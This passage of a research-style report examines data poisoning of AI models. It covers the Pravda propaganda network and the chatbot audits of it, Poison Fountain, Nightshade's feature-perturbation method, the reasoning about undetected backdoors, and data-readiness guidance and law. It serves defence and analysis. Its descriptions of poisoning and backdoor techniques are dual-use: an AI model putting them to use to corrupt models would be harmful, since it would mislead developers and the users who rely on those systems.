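As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance point to drift and abrupt, dramatic ones point to an attack. This is a good reason to investigate abrupt changes first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. In the guidance's own example, a change of units between miles and kilometres is abrupt but accidental. A careful attacker can spread changes over months, and a backdoor may not affect measured performance.

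The pattern of the errors can help an investigator tell an accident from an attack. Accidental errors usually share one ordinary cause, such as a single labeller, a conversion program or a date on which a supplier changed its format. The investigator can test that explanation by checking whether other data from the same source has the same fault. Errors that share an unusual phrase, benefit one company or fall just inside a filter's limits are harder to explain this way. But a suspicious pattern may still be innocent, as with the images that Carlini and colleagues found a domain speculator had swapped.

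Records of who changed the data, and when, can distinguish tampering from a mistake when the data alone can't. For example, 50 altered labels might look like a contractor's carelessness until the records show that the contractor's account changed them while the contractor was asleep. Without such records, an investigator may end up like Land and Bikel, with a model that has clearly learned something wrong and two explanations that fit equally well.

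Whether training data was corrupted by accident or by an attacker, the organisation first has to stop using it, go back to a clean copy and find out which models trained on the bad one. If it was an accident, the organisation can then fix the faulty step and search for errors in everything that passed through it, since the same fault usually causes the same kind of error. If it was an attack, the organisation also has to cancel the attacker's access, preserve evidence and check data that looks fine, because someone who planted visible errors may have planted hidden ones too. If the cause remains unclear and the model does something important, it is safer to treat the incident as an attack.

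Illegal images are an exception, because the duty to remove them doesn't depend on how they got into the dataset. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) told its users that European law required immediate deletion. An organisation that suspects someone planted such images can't simply keep the files while it investigates, and would have to work from access logs and hashes instead.

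## Attempts to poison models outside the laboratory

Showing that someone has poisoned a model in public use requires evidence that they meant to influence the model, that their material reached its training data or search results, and that the model behaves differently as a result. Public accounts of poisoning often use good evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

Users deliberately made Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive in 2016, but it is unclear whether they did so by poisoning its training data. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability it had overlooked. In some of the posts, Tay was repeating a user's words on request, which requires no learning. Tay composed others itself, but Microsoft didn't explain in its apology whether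 the users' messages had changed the model's parameters or whether the program had stored their phrases and reused them. Although the incident is good evidence that users can steer a live system, we can't conclude much from it about the poisoning of training data.

### The Pravda network

The most discussed recent case is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that have no original content and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt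 AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports 182 domains and subdomains aimed at 74 countries and regions. According to Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT*, the French agency VIGINUM says that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the network.

Few people read these sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one English-language site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, thought the sites' main purpose was to feed automated systems because they were so awkward to use. It called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached the same conclusion about the German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony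 zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

A lack of readers is only indirect evidence of intent, because an automated site costs little to run and might exist to rank in search engines or to impress whoever pays for it. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quotation shows that people in those circles had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

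### Pravda in training data

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for articles from Pravda's English-language site. According to its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes it easier to crawl, but many ordinary websites do the same.

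Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of one crawl even if it included them all. If they passed a developer's filters at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comment sections, about 2,200 would remain. Some developers also remove such material on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Latvian company blocked known propaganda sites and then discarded groups of Russian documents with keywords related to subjects such as geopolitics and war. The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

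DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. But that finding was about backdoors, which change a model's behavior when a prompt contains a specific trigger. Pravda's articles have no trigger, and on most subjects they are mixed with a great deal of other writing.

Nobody has yet shown that Pravda's articles changed a model through training. DFRLab looked for memorised text in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could write the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles existed, so the researchers tested older propaganda instead:

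- Common Crawl had archived an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that site's content.
- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built most of its pages so that the text appears only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. The archived pages that the researchers checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites used plain pages, and the model reproduced one of them almost exactly.

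Exposure therefore depends partly on web design choices that may have had nothing to do with AI. Models mostly memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, so a model that can't recite a page may still have been trained on it. And even if a model can finish RT's article, it won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about biological laboratories.

### Why two audits disagreed

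Most of the evidence about Pravda's effect comes from audits, in which researchers question chatbots and classify the answers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of cases, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

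A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

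The gap can't be explained by the three easy questions, which concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. Of the other ten questions, five came from NewsGuard's report and five asked about details so obscure that only Pravda-linked sources covered them. Even if all 21 bad answers came from those ten, the rate would be 21/320, or 6.6%.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its rules for classifying answers, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. The last objection is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate category for debunked stories, but nobody can settle it without the full data. The audits also covered different chatbots. The second took place weeks after NewsGuard's findings were widely reported, so some companies may have blocked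 the sites by then.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 citations came in answers to the narrower questions rather than those about widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because successful grooming should also show up mainly on obscure subjects, where there is little other text to dilute the planted claims. The authors acknowledge that a campaign could aim at data voids, but doubt that this one does, because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if nobody targets them. Their results do show that a user is unlikely to meet Pravda's claims without asking an unusual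 question.

Later audits confirm that results depend heavily on the questions asked. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, built its questions entirely from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream media had barely covered. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, though often with a warning or attribution. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reports that the think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation.

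| Audit | Source of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 10 of them narrow | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
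| GDI | The same questions | Presented the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Demos, in Lasi.lv | 50 stories from a sanctioned organisation | Used its content in a way that could spread propaganda | 16.6% |

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users get such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union about 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies survey figures on who uses chatbots for news by the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic and the average number of prompts per visit, then assumes that 18% of the answers are Russian-influenced, a rate from another organisation's test questions. The true number could be much lower if real users ask less leading or less obscure questions. It could also be higher, since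 the calculation assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots visits only once a month.

### Training or live search

When a model repeats propaganda, the source may be its training data or web pages it has just retrieved. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the paper's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through live search, because developers don't collect new data, retrain a model and release it in a day.

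The same reasoning applies to much of the evidence about Russian propaganda. Russian state media falsely reported in July 2026 that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When Mistral's model told GDI in August that this was true, it cited the Russian defence ministry. Asked eight times, the model sometimes presented the capture as fact, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia, and sometimes found no evidence for it. Links in an answer don't show what the model had learned in training, but an investigator can check for an effect of training by turning off web search and asking again.

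The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga changed its conclusion after looking more closely at this question. In September 2026, its director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely poisoned language models to influence Latvia's election. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026), the centre had found Russian propaganda in about 40% of answers to questions in Russian but very little in answers to those in Latvian. A similar test in another country had not shown the same pattern.

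The centre's full study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), came out in November and analysed 18,263 answers about the election from four AI assistants. It found sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the share didn't rise as the election approached, when a campaign aimed at voters should have intensified. The study attributed the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

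Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* gives more figures from the study that support this explanation. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden's election, but in at most 0.6% of answers in the other languages tested, so the pattern wasn't specific to Latvia. For Latvia, the share of Russian-language answers with hostile sources ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI Search to 57.5% for Gemini. All four assistants could search the same web, so most of this variation must come from the assistants.

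Pravda accounted for only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations. The assistants much more often cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the main explanation. The answers were generally factual, although they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. The citations are evidence of exposure to Russian sources, but not of a new campaign or an effect on anyone's vote.

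Blocking a site only partly deals with poisoned search results, though DFRLab argues that an operator can handle them this way and that poison in training data is much harder to undo. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in 1 of 34 answers, down from 30, but about as many answers still agreed with the false claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The same claims also appear on other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda because many were on mainstream sites.

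### Poison Fountain

Protesters who poison data often state their intent openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, says on its website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that the project wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism. The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. These links lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors.

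The number of sites that have adopted Poison Fountain is unknown, and so is its effect on any model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that anti-AI text of this general kind reaches Common Crawl, but only in small amounts from the sites they studied. Faulty code has no trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the data, and the web already contains plenty of accidentally faulty code. Poison Fountain would probably have to supply an enormous amount before a large developer noticed a difference.

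By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a wider movement. Some of its supporters want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated text, and others discuss uploading corrupted information for future models to train on. This is again mostly evidence of intent.

### Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago developed a more precise tool for artists, called Nightshade. It makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead an image generator trained on it. This is clean-label poisoning, because the artist doesn't need to write a false caption.

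Suppose an artist wants to protect a picture of a dog. Image generators contain a component, F, that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its visual features. Nightshade takes a picture of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a change δ to the dog picture x that makes

distance(F(x + δ), F(cat picture))

as small as possible, while keeping δ below a limit on how visible it may be. To a person the result still looks like a dog, and its caption still says "dog", but its features resemble a cat's. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

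Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen subject. A model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share show any one subject, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned pictures than the size of the dataset suggests. The damage also spread to related subjects, so poisoning "dog" affected prompts such as "puppy". Poisoning many subjects in the same model made its pictures worse in general.

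In most of these laboratory tests, the researchers further trained an existing model on far fewer images than were used in its original training. The results don't show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

Developers may also be able to undo the changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained a program on pictures with and without such protection to recognise the added pattern and subtract it. The program detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. Anyone can download Nightshade, so developers can make their own training examples for a program like this. A new version of Nightshade could protect pictures altered afterwards, but not those already in a developer's files.

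### Self-defence and bystanders

The argument for Nightshade as self-defence is that artists alter only their own pictures, and a developer who respects their wishes never trains on those pictures. Its creators describe it as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, calls data poisoning an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users, and compares it to make-up patterns that protect people from facial recognition.

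Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) presents data poisoning as a modern version of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage. It compares poisoners to Rosa Parks, who refused to give up a bus seat, and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. Unlike someone who anonymously uploads faulty code, Parks acted openly and accepted arrest. The hotel workers are a closer comparison, but their example also shows a problem with sabotage, since the guests who got salt in their coffee may have had no part in the dispute.

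TechRadar raises the concern that poison meant for ChatGPT might do more damage to a medical assistant, because large companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. Falsehoods planted on a web page can also mislead people who read it or whose chatbot finds it in a search. This objection applies much more strongly to false text and faulty code than to images altered with Nightshade, because an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people. But a researcher who downloads a public dataset may train on such pictures without knowing that the artist objected.

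### No confirmed backdoor

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of outsiders using web data to plant a backdoor in a major deployed model. Security companies sometimes suggest otherwise. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes the threat as "no longer theoretical", but its examples include malware in a Hugging Face repository, which is a different kind of attack, and Alber and colleagues' laboratory study of medical misinformation. Vectra AI also acknowledges that none of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens. Lakera, another security vendor, says that hidden prompts in code on GitHub poisoned a DeepSeek model, but it describes that model as fine-tuned. Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't show that outsiders backdoored the model DeepSeek offers to the public.

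How much the lack of confirmed cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real one would be to come to light. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that such a backdoor exists. If investigators would find and publish 90% of backdoors, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If they would find and publish only 10%, it should lower the estimate only to about 18%.

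The second figure is probably closer for a well-made backdoor, because normal tests don't reveal it and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models. An attacker who had one would want to keep it secret, and so might a developer who found it. But millions of users and several groups of auditors would have a chance to notice poison that made a model visibly worse or changed its answers on a political subject. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no such attempt has yet had a large effect through training.

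## What data systems need before deployment, and how far organisations have it

Suppose a company finds a false document in its retrieval store six weeks after someone planted it. Staff need to know who added the document, which models read it and which earlier copy of the store is clean. They can find out only if the company was already keeping the right records when it deployed the models. "AI-ready" has no agreed meaning, so it is more useful to define readiness as a list of checks that an organisation could fail.

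| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff can list every dataset that a given model learned from and every store it reads |
| Owner | Each source has one named person who approves changes and answers for errors |
| Access controls | Staff can list every person and program with write access, and justify each one |
| Version history | Staff can show what a file contained on a given date and who has changed it since |
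| Validation at intake | The system rejects a deliberately faulty file |
| Monitoring | A large overnight edit raises an alert, and someone investigates it |
| Tested rollback | Staff have practised going back to an earlier version of both the data and the model |

These requirements depend on one another. If a company keeps old versions of its data for 30 days but discovers poisoning after six weeks, it has no clean copy left, however well it has practised restoring one. It also has to keep an earlier model or be able to retrain, because restoring a training file doesn't repair a model already trained on the poisoned version.

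A company that rents a model can run these checks on its own documents, fine-tuning examples and user feedback, but it relies on what the supplier discloses about the pretraining data.

Readiness in this sense is different from data quality. A product database can be accurate today even if 4,000 employees can edit it without leaving a trace. Wrong labels can also be common in a locked archive with a complete change log.

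### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* covers many of the same topics. The NSA wrote this guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it in May 2025. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

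The guidance divides the risks into three areas: the data supply chain (data and models from third parties), maliciously modified data, and data drift. It matches these to six stages in the life of an AI system, taken from a NIST framework.

| Stage | Testing | Focus for data security | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Audit and impact assessment | Security and privacy measures from the start, threat modelling | Supply chain |
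| Collect and process data | Internal and external validation | Integrity, authenticity, encryption, access controls, anonymisation, secure transfer, collecting less data | Supply chain, modified data |
| Build and use the model | Model testing | Protection from tampering, data quality and privacy, a secure training environment | Supply chain, modified data |
| Verify and validate | Model testing | Security and adversarial testing, data integrity checks, formal verification where possible | Supply chain, modified data |
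| Deploy and use | Integration, compliance testing, validation | Strict access controls, secure storage and interfaces, monitoring for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operate and monitor | Audit and impact assessment | Continuous risk assessment, monitoring for breaches, secure deletion, regulatory compliance, incident response plans, regular audits | All three |

Under this scheme, staff should repeat verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and should protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. A company that trains on thumbs-up votes would therefore have to treat the voting button as an entry point for training data.

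The guidance also recommends ten general practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite.
2. Use hashes to check that data hasn't changed in storage or in transit.
3. Have whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, including isolated environments for sensitive work.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly, generally giving a model's outputs the same classification as its inputs.
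6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on devices that meet a US government standard for cryptography.
8. Use privacy techniques, such as masking personal details or training at several sites without pooling the data.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The first, second, third and fifth practices do the most against poisoning. Encryption and secure deletion mainly prevent theft, because a person with a valid account can alter an encrypted record as easily as an unencrypted one. The ten practices omit two items from the readiness list: a named owner for each source and a tested rollback. The guidance tells staff to abort a training run and audit the whole database if its security certificate fails a check, but a company that has never practised a rollback may not know what to do after the audit.

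The agencies recommend that developers of third-party models certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This has limited value against backdoors, since the dangerous ones are those nobody knows about. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled datasets unless they have the resources to check them.

If there are few poisoned examples, the guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. This should still help against general degradation, but Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results, published five months later, suggest that it does little against backdoors.

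Two widely used catalogues also cover poisoning. NIST's 2025 catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning separately. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, puts "Data and Model Poisoning" fourth in its 2025 top-ten list of risks for language-model applications. Both help an organisation name the threat it is defending against, but neither is a legal requirement.

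### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles are directly relevant to poisoning. Both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which the National Law Review says include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The two articles would probably cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not its spam filter.

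Article 10 is mostly about data quality. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, know where it came from, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The datasets must be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A developer could meet many of these requirements with careful documentation and still have weak access controls.

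Article 15(5), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training dataset ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). It doesn't mention retrieval stores. The article's general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs may cover them, but that duty concerns "unauthorised third parties". That term fits less well for an employee who misuses legitimate write access or a contractor who submits dishonest ratings.

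Neither article applies yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

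Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a developer must name the large public datasets it used, describe its crawlers and collection periods, and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

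The Commission designed these summaries mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The summaries could also help a customer find out whether a model was trained on a dataset with a known problem, such as LAION-5B. They wouldn't show whether the developer had checked the files against hashes. A list of scraped domains might also help an attacker who would otherwise have to guess which sites to target.

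Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search that had found five published summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The number may have risen since, as enforcement was still nearly seven months away. The paper also cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard document describing a model. These figures are useful because the researchers counted documents instead of asking companies about themselves. But they measure only what developers publish, and a developer with excellent internal records may publish very little.

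California has a similar disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data behind generative AI systems that they have made public since January 2022, covering 12 categories of information, as Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains. The AI company xAI sued to block it. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law, but, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, did not rule that it was constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

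Both disclosure laws are in force, but the AI Act's explicit duty to defend training data against poisoning won't begin until December 2027.

### What the surveys measure

Most figures on how organisations manage their data come from companies that sell data or security products. These companies choose the survey questions and the headline, and they benefit from finding large gaps in data management because their products are meant to close them. Respondents have an incentive to understate the gaps, since few executives like to call their own company careless, but the two biases don't necessarily cancel out.

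TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers. TrendAI, which sells a security platform, commissioned it from the research firm Sapio. In the survey, 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden, though it's unclear whether that means one in seven of all respondents (about 14%) or of those who felt pressured (about 10% of the total). 57% said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it, and 38% of organisations had comprehensive AI policies. These answers are evidence about pressure and policy, but a company with a comprehensive policy may still keep no version history of its data.

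Master data management means keeping one authoritative record of each customer, product or supplier. Semarchy (2026), which sells software for this, commissioned the research firm Censuswide to survey 1,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States and France in January and February. All worked at companies that used AI and had annual turnover of at least $200 million. Semarchy reports that 51% were implementing AI without master data management and 38% without enforcing data quality standards.

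According to its footnotes, Semarchy got those two numbers by subtracting from 100% the shares of executives who answered "Master Data Management (MDM)" and "Data quality solutions". A company that checks its data with its own scripts, and doesn't think of them as a "solution", would count as having no standards. Semarchy also reports that optimism about reaching AI goals doubled from 46% to 92% in a year. But the 2025 survey included heads of data as well as top executives, while the 2026 one included only top executives, so some of the increase may come from asking more senior people.

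A 2026 report from the security company Check Point found that 70% of organisations used generative AI in live systems and 64% had AI agents in pilot projects or production, but only 5% reported visibility into the AI tools in use on their premises. These figures come from Help Net Security's summary of the report, *Companies built AI into core systems before figuring out how to govern*, which doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't judge how precise they are.

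A study from the IT services group NTT DATA, which helps companies build such systems, found that few respondents thought their infrastructure could support AI at scale. Help Net Security's *New intelligence is moving faster than enterprise controls* shows that much of this was due to shortages of computing power and network capacity, which have little to do with poisoning. But respondents also said their organisations needed to do more to clean, safeguard and govern their data.

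Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026) is a joint project of a university centre and a company that sells data integrity software, so the university's involvement doesn't remove the commercial interest. Among respondents who used third-party data, 37% reported problems with its quality. IDM's *AI Ambition Outpaces Data Foundations* describes a benchmark report in which more than 72% of organisations had a chief data officer or equivalent, though 37% had seen turnover in the post.

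The table sets each requirement for readiness beside the closest figure from these surveys.

| Requirement | Closest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 5% have visibility into AI tools in use (Check Point) | Which datasets the tools learned from or read |
| Owner | More than 72% have a chief data officer (IDM) | Whether each source has an owner |
| Access controls | A "small percentage" apply consistent controls on staff use of AI services (Check Point) | Who can change the data |
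| Version history | None | |
| Validation at intake | 62% named data quality solutions (Semarchy) | Whether the checks would catch deliberate tampering |
| Monitoring | 31% lack observability or auditability over AI agents (TrendAI) | Whether anyone watches for changes to the data |
| Tested rollback | About 40% support a "kill switch" for AI systems (TrendAI) | Whether they have one, and whether they could restore clean data afterwards |

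The surveys make it plausible that many companies deploy AI before they are ready, but they can't show how many would fail the seven checks. They are least informative about version history and rollback, which matter most after someone finds poisoned data.

### The case for deploying early

Companies have reasons to deploy AI before their data systems are ready. Respondents to the NTT DATA study saw AI as central to competitiveness, and TrendAI's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026), the Australian version of its announcement, mentions competitors and internal demand. Some problems also appear only in use. A company can't know which questions customers will ask an assistant, or which of its manuals contradict each other, until people start using the assistant.

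Refusing to deploy AI may not keep it away from a company's data, because employees can paste documents into public chatbots. The NTT DATA study attributes unapproved use partly to easy access to those tools. An approved assistant with modest protections may be safer than a ban that staff ignore.

Whether to wait depends on what the delay costs and what it prevents. If each month of delay costs c, the preparations take t months, an incident would cost L, and preparing lowers the chance of one by Δp, then waiting pays when

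Δp × L > c × t

A hypothetical company loses $20,000 for each month it delays deployment and needs three months to prepare, so waiting would cost it $60,000. If a poisoning incident would cost $1 million, waiting is worthwhile if the preparations lower the chance of an incident by more than 6 percentage points. If the company can first limit the damage to $100,000, the preparations would have to lower that chance by more than 60 points, and the company should probably deploy now.

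The company might therefore deploy in stages, beginning with an assistant that reads 200 approved policy documents, which one person owns and nobody else can edit. The company would keep dated copies of the documents and wouldn't train the assistant on users' feedback. It could pass all seven checks for that small collection in a few days, even if its other data is in disorder. Readiness depends on the particular model and the data it uses, so a company doesn't have to fix everything before it deploys anything. EU law allows a similar approach. By August 2027, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, which Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* describes as a controlled environment for testing innovative systems for a limited time before they go on the market.

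A retrieval store is also a better place to start than fine-tuning, because staff can delete a bad document and the next answer will no longer use it. But they can't take back a payment that the assistant has already approved, so organisations have to limit the actions the system can take as well as the data.

Pilots tend to grow, which weakens this argument. Someone connects the shared drive, then the customer database, and nobody repeats the checks because the system is already running. Check Point found that some of the agents in its survey had privileged access to core systems. Such an agent could do just as much damage if it were called a pilot. A staged deployment is reasonable if each new data source has to pass the same checks as the first.

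### Whether unready organisations have more incidents

Δp is the hardest number to estimate, because none of these surveys compares incident rates between prepared and unprepared companies. Check Point reports that more than half of companies had at least one AI-related security incident, and the accompanying chart includes suspected as well as confirmed incidents. Poisoning was not among the most common kinds, which were unauthorised AI use, AI-generated phishing and deepfakes, and leaks of sensitive data.

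In Semarchy's survey, 22% of executives said concerns about data quality had delayed AI projects in the previous year, and 19% reported compliance problems linked to data protection rules. These are the executives' own explanations, however, and a delay may mean that someone noticed a problem in time.

A simple comparison of reported incidents could be badly misleading, because well-prepared companies detect a larger share of attacks. For example, attackers might poison the data of 20 out of 1,000 prepared companies and 60 out of 1,000 unprepared ones. If the prepared companies detect 80% of these attacks and the unprepared ones 10%, a survey would count 16 incidents in the first group and 6 in the second. Preparation would appear to raise the risk of poisoning, although it had cut it by two-thirds.

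Individual cases are better evidence of how missing controls cause harm. An access review, for example, should have found the uncancelled key that let an attacker into LiteLLM's systems in October. But investigators rarely look as closely at companies that made the same mistake without being breached, so cases like this can't show how much a given control lowers the risk.

A company can test its own defences without waiting for an attack. It could have someone add a harmless false document, such as a manual for a product that doesn't exist, to a test copy of its retrieval store without warning the staff who run it. If they haven't noticed the document after a month, the company's monitoring has failed the test, even if its executives have said in a survey that it works.

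## What attackers can do with exposed or unguarded data stores

An attacker with read access to a data store can copy its contents. Poisoning a model requires write access, which lets the attacker change what the model learns or retrieves. Most systems set the two permissions separately, so a store that anyone can read may still be protected from changes.

Reports about exposed databases usually establish only that outsiders could read the data. Researchers can prove read access without doing any harm, but the surest way to prove write access is to change somebody else's data. If a report doesn't mention write access, the researchers may not have tested for it.

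### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was becoming famous for its R1 model. According to Wiz, they found about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, and then checked for services other than ordinary web pages. Within minutes, they found a database that anyone could open without a password.

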